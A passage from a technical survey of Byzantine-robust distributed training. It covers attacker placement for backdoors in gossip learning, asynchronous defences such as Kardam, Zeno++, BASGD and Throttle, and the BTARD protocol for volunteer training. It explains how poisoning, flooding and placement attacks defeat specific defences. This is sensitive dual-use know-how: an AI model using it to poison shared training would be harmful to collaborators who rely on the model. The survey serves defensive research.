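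The refined version did the most damage on most of the networks Piaseczny and colleagues tested, with reported gains of 14.5% to 46.2%, and up to 678.6% in some cases. Choosing nodes by eigenvector centrality, which scores a node highly if its neighbours also score highly, worked well on small networks but less well as they grew. Piaseczny and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the damage, which the most central nodes don't maximize. The bound makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it, since the actual damage can be well above the bound.

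Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, replaced such rules of thumb with a measure of exposure. For every honest node, they add up the weight with which the attackers' values reach it over all rounds of gossip, directly or through other nodes, then average these totals over the honest nodes. In a three-node line A – B – C with link weights of 1/3, two rounds give an exposure of 0.67 if B is the attacker and 0.39 if C is. The measure depends only on the network and the number of rounds, so a defender can also use it to find the positions that most need protection.

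They compared placements on six types of network, each with 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine. All honest nodes used plain gossip and had similar data. The table shows how often a backdoor worked on the honest nodes after 30 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Random positions | Most links | Spread out | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 39% | 37% | 43% | 44% |
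| Linked groups (dragonfly) | 41% | 39% | 46% | 45% |
| Scale-free | 20% | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Loose communities | 27% | 56% | 30% | 65% |
| Core and periphery | 17% | 50% | 32% | 61% |
| Links only to nearby nodes | 32% | 29% | 36% | 49% |

Placing attackers at the nodes with the most links works well in networks with hubs, while spreading them out works better where most nodes have similar positions. The exposure measure gave the best or nearly the best placement in every case, although some results varied widely between runs. The pattern was similar for an attack that only lowered accuracy. The highest-exposure placements lowered it by about 21 percentage points on average, and random placements by 13 to 20, depending on the network.

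### Testing a defence with badly placed attackers

The exposure measure assumes plain gossip, but the attacker positions chosen with it can also defeat a robust rule. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, in which a node rejects models that are too far from its own. They used two 20-node networks from the original tests of BALANCE, each with four attackers, and changed only the attackers' positions. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on the random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on the ring. In some cases BALANCE did worse than plain averaging, possibly because it rejected honest models while the attackers' models stayed within its limit.

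The ring is an extreme case because any two attackers that aren't next to each other split the honest nodes into separate groups, which violates the assumption that the honest nodes form a connected network. The random network doesn't have this built-in weakness, so its result is more concerning.

Researchers have no common practice for placing attackers in tests. Gabrielli and Tolomei cite earlier papers that chose positions at random, fixed them by hand or made the last nodes on the list Byzantine. In the tests of CS+ on random networks, every honest node had exactly four Byzantine neighbours, which rules out an attacker who concentrates on a few important nodes. Two defences with the same reported accuracy and the same number of attackers may therefore have been tested against very different threats.

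## Stale and over-frequent updates: asynchronous training from Kardam to Throttle

The defences described so far work in rounds, even when they tolerate late messages. Asynchronous SGD has no rounds, so most gradients are stale by the time the server applies them. With eleven equally fast workers, the server makes ten other updates while each worker computes, so every gradient has a staleness of 10.

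### How staleness limits the step size

Stale gradients can make training unstable even when every worker is honest. Take the cost x²/2, whose gradient at x is x. If every gradient has staleness τ, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − η · x(t − τ)

With a step size η of 1 and no staleness, a model that starts at 1 reaches the minimum at 0 in one step. With a staleness of 1, it also moves from 1 to 0, but the next gradient still comes from the model at 1 and pushes it on to −1. It then moves through −1, 0, 1 and 1 and repeats the cycle forever. The model converges only if

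η < 2 · sin(π / (2(2τ + 1)))

This limit is 2 without staleness, 1 for a staleness of 1 and about 0.15 for a staleness of 10. Eleven workers compute eleven times as many gradients as one, but here their largest safe step is 13 times smaller. In real training, noise often requires small steps anyway, so staleness usually slows training less than this example suggests.

Early proofs also overstated the harm done by stale gradients from honest workers. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, describe two proofs from 2022 in which the convergence rate doesn't depend on the longest delay. The proofs compare the real model with an imaginary one that has no delays. At most n − 1 gradients are still on their way at any moment, so the two models differ by at most n − 1 gradients, however late they arrive. This argument fails when some workers are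 Byzantine, because the imaginary model may itself consist mostly of malicious updates.

### What an attacker gains

An asynchronous server has no round of gradients to compare. It could combine successive gradients instead, but Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Zeno++* that one Byzantine worker may have sent them all.

Delays also make an attacker's odd gradient harder to distinguish from an honest one. Suppose the loss is x²/2, and an attacker reads the model at x = 4, computes the correct gradient, 4, and holds it back until the model has reached x = 0.5. With a step size of 0.15, this gradient moves the model past the minimum to x = −0.1, but a slow honest machine could have sent the same message.

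An attacker that sends gradients faster also contributes a larger share of the updates. If nine honest workers each send one gradient a minute and a Byzantine worker sends nine, half of all updates are malicious, although only a tenth of the workers are. Otsuka and colleagues call this a flooding attack. The extra updates also raise the staleness of each honest gradient to 17, compared with 9 if the attacker sent one gradient a minute like the others.

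### Kardam: two filters

Damaskinos and colleagues proposed Kardam in 2018. They claimed it was the first defence for asynchronous SGD, according to the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022). In Kardam, the server applies two filters to each gradient.

The Lipschitz filter rejects a gradient that has changed unusually sharply relative to how much the model has changed. It measures only change, so it can't catch a worker that sends the same false vector every time. LIUBEI later adapted the filter to check models.

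The frequency filter limits how much a few workers can dominate training. According to Xie and colleagues, Kardam requires that at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 successive gradients come from honest workers. With one attacker, at least two of any three successive gradients must be honest. The attacker in the example violates this condition by sending every second gradient.

Kardam also shrinks stale gradients, for instance by multiplying them by 1/(1 + τ). Without the frequency filter, this would make flooding worse. If every other gradient comes from the attacker, the attacker's gradients have a staleness of 1 and keep half their size, while honest gradients have a staleness of 17 and keep an eighteenth. This raises the attacker's share of the total weight from 50% to 90%.

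Kardam converges almost surely if, among other assumptions, fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine and the server can reliably identify the sender of each gradient.

Kardam performed poorly in tests by Xie and colleagues, in which attackers multiplied their gradients by −10. It rejected all the Byzantine gradients, but also nearly 99% of the honest ones, and learned less than a server that trained alone on a small dataset. However, at least four of the ten workers were Byzantine, more than Kardam is meant to tolerate, and the tests did not ensure that honest gradients arrived often enough.

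In *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, Yang and Li (2020) ran a fairer test of the same attack, with only 3 Byzantine workers out of 30. They varied the number of attackers that Kardam was configured to tolerate.

| Attackers allowed for | Honest gradients rejected | Byzantine gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.12% | 51.08% |
| 8 | 56.53% | 56.44% |
| 14 | 89.07% | 89.08% |

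The filters did no better than discarding gradients at random. In a test without attackers, Kardam also took about 30% longer than ordinary asynchronous SGD to make the same number of passes over the data.

### Zeno++: checking each gradient against clean data

Zeno++ gives the server its own small set of clean validation data. The server computes a gradient v on these data and refreshes it after at most k updates. It rescales every arriving gradient to the length of v, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a very long vector. It accepts the rescaled gradient g if

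γ · (v · g) − ρ · ‖g‖² ≥ −γ · ε

where γ is the step size, ρ penalizes long updates and ε sets how much the server tolerates. The left side estimates how much the update will reduce the validation loss, minus the penalty. If θ is the angle between v and g, the condition is equivalent to

cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

Xie and colleagues used γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. When v has length 1, g passes if cos θ is at least −0.08, so g can point slightly more than 90° away from v. When v is shorter than about 0.31, g passes whatever its direction, even if it points opposite to v. One such update is short and does little harm, but Zeno++ doesn't limit how many an attacker can send.

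In return, the method needs no information about who sent a gradient, how stale it is or how many workers are Byzantine. Inventing extra identities therefore doesn't help an attacker pass the test. Xie and colleagues proved convergence for smooth non-convex loss functions, provided the validation data resemble the training data and v is recent.

The Zeno++ theorem gives a rate of 1/√T after T accepted updates, but it requires γ to shrink as 1/T and ρ as 1/√T. The ratio ρ/γ then grows with √T, so in a long enough run no gradient would pass the test, not even v itself. If ρ is small enough for the server to keep accepting gradients, the bound retains a constant error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Zeno++ gets arbitrarily close to a point where the gradient is zero.

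The tests used ten workers and CIFAR-10, with 2,500 of the 50,000 training images set aside for validation. When four workers sent gradients multiplied by −10, Zeno++ learned only slightly more slowly than asynchronous SGD without an attack. With eight such workers, Zeno++ still made reasonable progress despite rejecting about half of the honest gradients, while Kardam and undefended training failed. A server that trained only on the 2,500 validation images did much worse, so the workers' data helped.

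The main practical obstacle is the need to store validation data on the server. Yang and Li point out that this can create privacy and legal risks in federated learning, where participants normally keep their data to themselves.

### Why the fastest replies are a bad sample

A server can wait for only the fastest k replies in each round, which avoids delays from slow workers without making training fully asynchronous. This works well when every worker is honest, but attackers can always reply first. *dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024) addresses this with a validation gradient like the one in Zeno++.

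In the first round, the server waits for all workers and takes the coordinate-wise median of their gradients. It measures how far this median is from the validation gradient and how well the two agree in direction. In later rounds, it accepts only gradients that do at least as well as that median on both measures, and stops waiting once it has k of them. If fewer than k pass, it waits for all workers and averages the gradients it has accepted.

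Yan and colleagues tested dSTAR with 25 workers, 35% of them Byzantine and much faster than the rest. The number of gradients per update, k, was initially 8, so without the filter the attackers could have supplied all of them. dSTAR reached about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both inner-product manipulation (IPM) and ALIE. The best competing method reached 93% under one of the attacks but only 41% under the other. The average time between updates fell from 7.62 to 3.79 seconds.

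This design still depends on a clean validation set and an honest majority in the first round. Waiting for n − f replies, as nodes do in LEARN, requires no validation data but takes longer.

### BASGD: restoring a batch with buffers

Yang and Li's method, buffered asynchronous SGD (BASGD), lets the server use a median or trimmed mean again without holding any data.

1. The server assigns each worker to one of B buffers.
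2. When a gradient arrives, the server averages it with the others in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the latest model.
3. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule to the B averages and updates the model.
4. It then empties the buffers.

Suppose ten workers share three buffers, and the attacker sends nine times as many gradients as anyone else, all of which go into the same buffer. If the two clean buffers average 1.0 and 1.2 and the attacker pulls the third to −50, the median is still 1.0. But the honest workers who share the attacker's buffer lose their influence.

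With r Byzantine workers, at most r buffers can contain false gradients, so the median needs at least 2r + 1 buffers. More buffers give more protection, but they make the server wait for more workers. If every worker has its own buffer, the server must receive a gradient from each of them before every update. With a single buffer, BASGD becomes ordinary asynchronous SGD.

Training would stop if all of a buffer's workers went silent. So if the server hasn't updated the model for a set time, it empties all the buffers and spreads the active workers evenly across them. This assignment relies on workers' identities being genuine, since an attacker posing as many workers could reach every buffer.

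Yang and Li count a worker as Byzantine if its staleness exceeds a fixed limit. If at most r workers in total are Byzantine, and the robust rule has a suitable guarantee for synchronous training, BASGD's average squared gradient falls to the same constant error as in that guarantee. Staleness slows this fall but doesn't increase the constant error. A more general theorem covers any rule that resists enough outliers, but its error grows with the number of parameters.

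Otsuka and colleagues object that flooding can break any assumption that limits staleness. BASGD is less vulnerable to flooding than they suggest. Its server can't update the model until honest workers have filled the clean buffers, so an attacker can't trigger extra updates just by sending extra gradients.

The experiments used 30 workers, 3 or 6 of them Byzantine. On CIFAR-10, BASGD far outperformed Kardam against random noise and against gradients multiplied by −10. BASGD was weaker against IPM and ALIE, in which attackers build their gradients from the honest workers' gradients. In a language-modelling test, BASGD with the trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam under these two attacks.

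The momentum variant, BASGDm, changes only the workers, which send running averages of their gradients. It did better than BASGD under IPM and ALIE, and in the language-modelling test it beat Kardam with every robust rule tested. BASGDm took about 2–10% longer than ordinary asynchronous SGD, depending on the rule. Accuracy without attackers also fell as the number of buffers rose. The Byzantine workers in these tests had no speed advantage, so the results provide little evidence about flooding.

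### Counting malicious updates

BASGD's guarantee depends on how many workers are Byzantine. Dahan and Levy's *Weight for Robustness* (2025) takes a different approach in which, according to Otsuka and colleagues, the server combines each arriving gradient with the latest gradients from all the other workers, using weights that reduce the effect of staleness. This lets the server update the model on every arrival and still use a robust rule.

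The analysis limits the share of updates that come from Byzantine workers, rather than the share of workers that are Byzantine. The share of updates reflects attackers' influence more accurately when workers run at different speeds. Three slow attackers among ten workers might send only a twentieth of the updates, while one fast attacker might send half.

But assuming this limit doesn't enforce it. The attacker in the running example supplies half of all updates and could easily send more, and no robust rule works when malicious inputs hold half the weight. The assumption is reasonable if the attackers' hardware or network connection limits their speed, but not if they can send made-up vectors without computing anything.

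### Throttle: smaller weights for repeated updates

Otsuka and colleagues' own method, Throttle, limits a worker's influence however fast it sends gradients. In each round, a worker's first gradient has a weight of 1/n. Its next gradients have weights of 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q is greater than 1. The total weight of one worker therefore can't exceed

1/n + 1/(q − 1)

A round ends once every worker has sent at least one gradient. The server then sends all workers the same model, and they abandon any computation in progress, so each worker's first gradient in a round is computed from the same model, as in synchronous training.

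These first gradients still arrive one at a time, so the server can't use a median. It clips each one around a centre, which in the experiments is based on the average of the previous round's first gradients. It can apply each one immediately after clipping, and by the end of the round the clipped gradients add up to a robust average. The server also clips every repeated gradient to a fixed length.

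As q grows without limit, repeated gradients lose all their weight and Throttle becomes synchronous robust SGD, while q near 1 makes it close to ordinary asynchronous SGD. Security depends heavily on q. The table is for a round in which nine honest workers each send one gradient and one attacker sends any number.

| q | Attacker's maximum weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 92% |
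| 1.5 | 2.1 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 19% |

If the attacker sends nine gradients, Throttle with q = 1.5 gives it 69% of the weight, compared with 50% in ordinary asynchronous SGD. The share is larger because Throttle gives a first gradient a weight of only 1/10 and a second a weight of 2/3. Clipping still limits the length of each malicious update, but the attacker's share falls below half only when q is greater than 2.25.

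The convergence theorem doesn't assume any limit on the attackers' speed. It does assume that all honest workers draw from the same data and that none of their gradients is longer than G. For f attackers, it leaves an error of the order of

θ · G² · f² / (q − 1)²

plus a term for gradient noise. Here θ is the number of rounds divided by the number of effective steps, which count repeated gradients at their reduced weights. With ten workers, one attacker and q = 1.1, θ can't be smaller than 1/101, so this error is at least about 0.99 · G², ignoring constants. The squared gradient could never exceed G² in the first place, so the theorem offers almost no protection at this setting. Momentum alone can't remove this error either, because it remains even when gradients have no noise.

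### How Throttle performed

Otsuka and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. In the flooding tests, the attackers sent fixed or random vectors, which made up between a third and 94% of all updates. Throttle generally stayed accurate when several older methods lost much of their accuracy.

The exception was IPM, under which Throttle reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm and 94.0% for a version of Dahan and Levy's method. Both of those methods use momentum. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding it to Throttle would narrow the gap, but this isn't simple because momentum accumulates stale gradients in asynchronous training.

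In a simpler test with 40 honest workers, Throttle made more progress per gradient than both ordinary asynchronous and synchronous SGD. q = 1.1 was the better of the two settings tried, but it gives little protection against flooding. Progress per gradient also doesn't measure how much time a user would save.

A silent attacker may be more dangerous to Throttle than a fast one. If one worker never replies, the round never ends, every other worker's weight keeps shrinking, and the model eventually stops changing. BASGD can reassign its workers when this happens, but the published version of Throttle has no equivalent.

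Most of the attacks in these tests came from synchronous training. Yang and Li used IPM and ALIE, as did Otsuka and colleagues. Both groups gave the attackers each honest worker's last gradient, since there was no current round to copy from. The flooding attackers exploited speed but didn't adapt their vectors to the honest workers' vectors. None of these tests included an attacker that computes correct gradients and releases them when they will do the most harm.

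### Asynchronous training without a server

All five asynchronous methods rely on an honest server that holds the only current copy of the model. They also require the server to have other information.

| Method | What the server needs | What limits a fast attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Kardam | Worker identities and past gradients | The frequency filter |
| Zeno++ | Clean validation data | Only the test of each gradient |
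| BASGD | Worker identities and a limit on attackers | One buffer per worker |
| Dahan and Levy | The latest gradient from every worker | An assumption about their share of updates |
| Throttle | Worker identities and a reply from everyone in each round | Shrinking weights |

*Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (Jin, He and Dai, 2019) removes the server. Each worker keeps its own model and wakes at random times. It then requests every other worker's model, averages some of them with its own and takes a gradient step. Because a worker requests models only when it is ready to use them, an attacker can't flood it with unrequested ones.

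If a worker knows that at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, it accepts the n − f − 1 models closest to its own. The convergence proof assumes that each accepted model equals the worker's own model plus random noise that averages zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker that makes small changes in the same direction every time, as in ALIE.

If a worker doesn't know f, it accepts only models within a shrinking distance of its own that seem likely to do better on its local data. Jin and colleagues' proof for this version allows any number of attackers, because the distance limit eventually reduces their influence to nothing. The limit also does this to the influence of honest workers, so the theorem shows that attackers do no lasting harm, but not that collaboration helps. The proof also treats gradients from small batches as if they had no noise.

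Both proofs require strongly convex cost functions, which excludes ordinary neural networks. They also assume that every worker can reach every other and that replies always arrive on time. Each worker decides independently when to compute, but the network is synchronous.

LEARN allows unlimited message delays, and CS+'s guarantee allows for some missing messages on a sparse network, but both still organize their exchanges into rounds. *Fast and Efficient Asynchronous Gossip Algorithm* (2026) studies gossip without rounds, in which one randomly chosen pair of neighbours averages its values at a time. It proves that this process still converges despite small errors, provided that the squares of the errors have a finite sum. The errors in that analysis come from the algorithm's own optimization steps. A Byzantine neighbour that pushes a node by the same amount at every contact violates the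 condition, and clipping the push to a fixed radius wouldn't restore it.

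## BTARD: volunteers training one model over the internet

Most of the defences so far compare a message with other messages or test it on the receiver's own data. When the training data are public, a peer can also redo another peer's computation and check whether the results match. Redoing every gradient would double the work, so Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), a protocol Gorbunov and colleagues published in 2022, checks a few at random and bans peers whose results don't match. They designed it for volunteers, small labs and companies that want to train one model together without trusting one another.

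### Volunteers and All-Reduce

In volunteer computing, people donate their computers' idle time to a shared project. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 700,000 volunteers gave the project Folding@home 2.43 exaFLOPs of computing power for COVID-19 research in April 2020. Many such projects consist of separate jobs, so if one computer fails, another can take over its job.

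Training a single model is harder to divide, because the computers have to keep exchanging gradients. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) puts typical home connections at 10–100 megabits per second, about a thousand times slower than the links inside a computing cluster. Volunteers can reduce the traffic by using very large batches. Each computer processes as many examples as it can, and they exchange gradients only when they have processed enough in total.

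The exchange uses All-Reduce, a family of methods that give every machine the average of all the machines' vectors. BTARD builds on a version called Butterfly All-Reduce. With 16 peers, each peer cuts its gradient into 16 parts. Peer 1 collects everyone's first part, averages them and sends the result back to everyone. Peer 2 does the same for the second part, and so on. If the model has 16 million parameters, each peer sends about 30 million numbers, half of them parts of its own gradient and half copies of the average it computed. Adding more peers barely changes this total. A central server would have to receive 256 million numbers and send out as many.

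Each peer therefore acts as a server for one part of the model, so a Byzantine peer can cheat in two ways. It can contribute a false gradient, or it can return a false average for the part it handles.

### One training step

The peers use digital signatures and know one another's public keys. A BTARD step works as follows.

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of examples. A public random seed determines the batch, so a peer can't pick examples that suit an attack, and anyone can later repeat the computation.
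2. Each peer splits its gradient into n parts and broadcasts a signed hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, so the peer can't alter its gradient afterwards without exposing itself.
3. Each peer sends its parts to the peers that handle them, and they check the parts against the hashes.
4. The peer in charge of a part combines what it has received with a robust rule, CenteredClip. It broadcasts a hash of the result and then sends everyone the result itself.
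5. The peers jointly draw a random number, which they use to check the results and choose validators.
6. All peers update their models. In the next step, the validators recompute other peers' gradients instead of computing their own.

The hashes also prevent equivocation, because only one version of a result can match the published hash. The other peers ban any peer that signs two conflicting hashes.

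CenteredClip, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts with a guess v for the average. It then repeats

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (g_i − v) · min(1, τ / ‖g_i − v‖)

until v stops moving. Here g_i is the part that peer i sent and τ is the clipping radius. With a very large τ the result is the ordinary average, and as τ shrinks it approaches the geometric median.

Suppose three honest peers send 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for one parameter and an attacker sends −19. With τ = 0.5, the result is about 1.03, compared with an honest average of 1.2.

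### Checking an aggregator with one number

Once v has converged, the clipped differences between it and the peers' vectors sum to zero. The peers could use this to check an aggregator, but each peer would need every vector, which would require the traffic that All-Reduce avoids.

The peers check a random projection instead. They draw a random direction z only after every aggregator has published the hash of its result, because an aggregator that knew z beforehand could choose an error that the projection wouldn't detect. Each peer then broadcasts a single number s_i, the dot product of z and its clipped difference. These numbers add up to zero if the aggregator computed its result correctly, and almost certainly don't if it didn't.

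Suppose the fourth peer in the example sends an ordinary 1.2 but is also the aggregator. The correct result is now 1.2. If the peer announces 1.1 instead, the four differences are −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4. To hide this, it would have to bring the total to zero by reporting its own difference as −0.3 instead of 0.1. Another peer could then detect the false report only by recomputing the fourth peer's gradient.

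In theory, an aggregator can't cheat undetected unless it or an accomplice also misreports a number that a validator can check. If an honest validator catches the accomplice, the peers ban the aggregator too, because the aggregator should have flagged the accomplice's false number.

### Drawing validators that nobody can predict

If an attacker knew in which steps a validator would check it, it could cheat in all the others. A single peer trusted to choose the validators might be malicious, so the peers choose them together at random, using a coin-tossing protocol based on one that Manuel Blum published in 1983.

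1. Each peer picks a random string of bits and broadcasts a hash of it.
2. When all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their strings, and everyone checks them against the hashes.
3. The peers combine the strings bit by bit: a bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of peers have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise.

For example, 0110, 1011 and 0001 give 1100. The result is random as long as one honest peer picks its string at random, because the others had to commit to theirs before seeing it.

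The last peer to reveal its string can still work out the result early and force a new draw by refusing to continue. It could use this to reject results it dislikes. BTARD prevents this by banning any peer that drops out and repeating the draw without it.

### Accusations and mutual removal

If a validator's result doesn't match the published hashes, the validator accuses the peer it checked. All peers then recompute the disputed gradient and ban the accused if the accusation is correct, or the accuser if it isn't. Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi for this rule.

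The penalty for false accusations keeps attackers from using them to remove honest peers or to make everyone repeatedly redo computations. Each attacker can waste the group's time this way only once. The peers don't need to vote on a ban, because they all see the same broadcasts and should reach the same result.

Some offences leave no public evidence. If peer B never sends peer A its part of the gradient, the other peers can't tell whether B withheld it or A is lying. A can then have B removed without proof, but the peers remove A as well.

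Removing both peers can eliminate an honest one, but it doesn't help a Byzantine minority become a majority. If 7 of 16 peers are Byzantine and one of them removes an honest peer along with itself, 6 of the remaining 14 are Byzantine, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%. If all seven did this, only two honest peers would remain, and they could still train the model correctly, although with far less computing power.

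### How long attackers last

Suppose seven of 16 peers are attackers that send false gradients in every step. Each step, the peers draw one validator and one different peer for it to check. An honest validator catches any attacker it checks, but an attacker drawn as validator approves everyone. At the start, the chance of drawing an honest validator and an attacker for it to check is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 26%.

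With nine honest peers and b attackers left, the average wait for the next ban is (9 + b)(8 + b)/(9b) steps.

| Attackers left | Chance of a ban per step | Average steps until the next ban |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 6 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 25% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 23% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 20% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 16% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 10.0 |

The peers catch all seven attackers after about 37 steps on average. By then the attackers have sent about 124 false gradients, or about 18 each. If they cheated in only one step out of ten, they would stay about ten times as long but wouldn't send more false gradients on average.

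Gorbunov and colleagues report that in tests with 16 peers, the last attacker was usually banned within 150 steps. In a larger test with 31 attackers among 64 peers and four validators, the same arithmetic gives an average of about 50 steps, but the bans took 100 to 150. That is still short compared with a training run of many thousands of steps.

### The cost in traffic

In one step, each peer exchanges about as much gradient data as in ordinary All-Reduce. It also receives hashes and check numbers from every peer for every part. The total per peer is of the order of

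d + n²

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of peers. With a billion parameters and 100 peers, n² is only 10,000. If each parameter takes two bytes, the whole group sends about 400 gigabytes of gradients per step, compared with about 4 petabytes with reliable broadcast.

The extra computation consists of the audits and the clipping. One validator among 16 peers uses a sixteenth of the group's computing power, and two use an eighth. When the peers trained a language model, clipping on an ordinary processor took less than 3% of the time for each step, or less than 4% during an attack.

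### Why bans can remove the permanent error

Many of the methods described so far leave a permanent error, but in BTARD attackers can damage the model only until honest validators catch them. Once all the attackers are gone or have stopped cheating, ordinary training can undo the damage.

Gorbunov and colleagues proved that BTARD can reach any desired accuracy. To bring the size of the gradient down to ε, the number of steps it needs is of the order of

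1/ε² + σ²/(n · ε⁴) + n² · δ · σ²/(m · ε²)

ignoring constants. Here σ² is the gradient noise, δ is the share of attackers and m is the number of validators. Only the last term comes from the attackers. Halving ε makes it four times as large but makes the noise term 16 times as large, so at high accuracy the attackers hardly affect training time.

This theorem covers far fewer attackers than the tests used. It requires that attackers make up at most a tenth of the peers that aren't validating, which allows only one attacker among 16. It also doesn't show that clipping helps, because this version of the proof uses the plain average. A separate check limits the damage by making the peers redo an aggregation if more than half of them report that the result is too far from their own gradients.

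A second version does use CenteredClip, but it assumes that everyone knows how many attackers are active in each step, which Gorbunov and colleagues call unrealistic. The guarantee for CenteredClip is also loose. It limits the squared error to about 4,000 · δ · σ², where σ² now measures the squared distance between two honest vectors. With one attacker among 16, this is 250σ², a much weaker guarantee than picking one honest gradient at random would give. The tests are therefore the main evidence that clipping is useful.

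### Image classification with seven attackers

In the first tests, 16 peers trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Seven Byzantine peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them. Gorbunov and colleagues tried weak clipping (τ = 10), which affected almost no honest vectors, and strong clipping (τ = 1), which affected almost half. They ran each test five times.

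The attackers used sign flipping, label flipping, inner-product manipulation, ALIE and huge vectors in a shared random direction. With strong clipping, one validator was enough to counter every attack except ALIE, which required two. Clipping barely shortens ALIE's small false values, and strong clipping is especially vulnerable to them because it makes the result behave more like a median. Weak clipping was least effective against the huge vectors.

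In another attack, the Byzantine peers sent their own genuine gradients 1,000 steps late. Unlike an asynchronous server, BTARD can detect this because each peer must use the current model and a known batch. When a validator recomputes the gradient, an old one doesn't match. One validator was again enough. However, the attackers used a fixed delay rather than choosing when an old gradient would do the most harm.

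Without an attack, BTARD's final accuracy with strong clipping was 0.6 percentage points lower than ordinary All-Reduce's, and with weak clipping it was 0.1 points higher. The comparison methods, which included the geometric median and the original CenteredClip, failed against most attacks even though they had a trusted server.

Starting the attack at step 10,000 made little difference. One validator was enough at either clipping strength when the attackers cheated only once every ten steps, or when there were only three of them.

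### A language model, and the attacks left out

Gorbunov and colleagues then trained the language model ALBERT-large on Wikipedia text. They again used 16 machines, seven of them Byzantine, with one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to retrain it to the same point from scratch. Without an attack, BTARD's loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary All-Reduce.

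The 64-machine test covered only sign flipping and the random-direction attack, with one run of each. In both runs, the model caught up with normal training after about 150 steps. The test left out ALIE and inner-product manipulation because the attackers would have needed an extra All-Reduce in every step to find the honest average. That requirement makes these attacks harder to carry out in practice, but ALIE was also the only attack that defeated a single validator on images.

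All of these attacks falsified gradients. Byzantine validators stayed silent instead of accusing honest peers, and none of the listed attacks involved an aggregator sending a false average. The attacks therefore didn't test BTARD's protection against false accusations and false averages, which rests on its design and proofs. The language-model training also ran on rented cloud computers with fast connections, which are much easier to coordinate than volunteers' home computers.

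### What the peers must have in common

BTARD works only if every peer can use the same data, because peers check one another's gradients by recomputing them. A hospital, for example, couldn't use it to train on patient records without giving strangers access to them. Shared data also keep honest peers from being mistaken for attackers, since every peer draws its batches from the full dataset.

The peers' calculations must also match exactly, because any difference in a gradient changes its hash. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that different GPUs often add numbers in different orders and so get slightly different results. If volunteers use different hardware, a hash check could therefore ban an honest one for a rounding error.

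Finally, every peer has to be able to reach every other peer in time. BTARD treats a message that misses the deadline as a violation, and the recipient can respond by removing both itself and the sender. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that each such removal eliminates at least one attacking peer, but this holds only if honest peers never miss a deadline.

Volunteers often miss deadlines. In experiments with several hundred volunteers, Diskin and colleagues found that at least one participant had network problems in most training steps. If two honest volunteers briefly lose contact, BTARD can remove both. Diskin and colleagues instead average in small groups that change each round, so a lost connection affects only one group. With 16 peers in groups of four, two rounds give the exact average. A longer deadline would not be enough to combine this method with BTARD, because BTARD's checks assume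 that each part has a single aggregator that receives data from every peer.

### Letting newcomers earn their place

The basic protocol starts with a list of peers and can remove peers but not add them. An open project also needs to admit newcomers, which exposes it to Sybil attacks and lets banned attackers return under new names.

To limit both problems, Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers prove they can do the work before they gain any influence. A newcomer computes a gradient in every step and adds a signed hash of it to a public record. The others leave these gradients out of the average, and the newcomer can't aggregate or validate. Randomly chosen validators check some of the newcomer's entries. After T successful checks, the newcomer becomes a full member. If it misses a step or fails a check, the others ban it.

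This means an attacker loses influence by spreading one GPU over several identities. Suppose it has one GPU and two identities, and computes half of each identity's gradients. Each identity has a 1/2 chance of passing a check, so its chance of passing ten is about 1 in 1,000. On average the attacker ends up with 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one if it had used the GPU for a single identity. Its influence therefore depends mainly on how much computing power it has. At most one newcomer for every two full members can be on probation at a time, so a large number of new identities can't overwhelm the validators.

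Probation also delays honest newcomers. With 16 honest peers and one validator per step, ten checks take about 160 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest choosing T so that training can recover from an attack before a banned attacker can complete probation and rejoin. In their tests, a probation lasting 10% of the training run was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery.

"Secure Distributed Training at Scale" presents the rule as a heuristic and doesn't prove convergence for it. Attackers can keep coming back as long as they do honest work in between, so the argument that bans eventually end all attacks no longer applies. Byzantine validators can also approve one another without doing the work and use the time they save to support extra identities. The defense therefore works only if attackers control somewhat less than half of the total computing power. In a project with a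 few dozen volunteers, an attacker might exceed that limit by renting a few dozen GPUs.

### What later projects used

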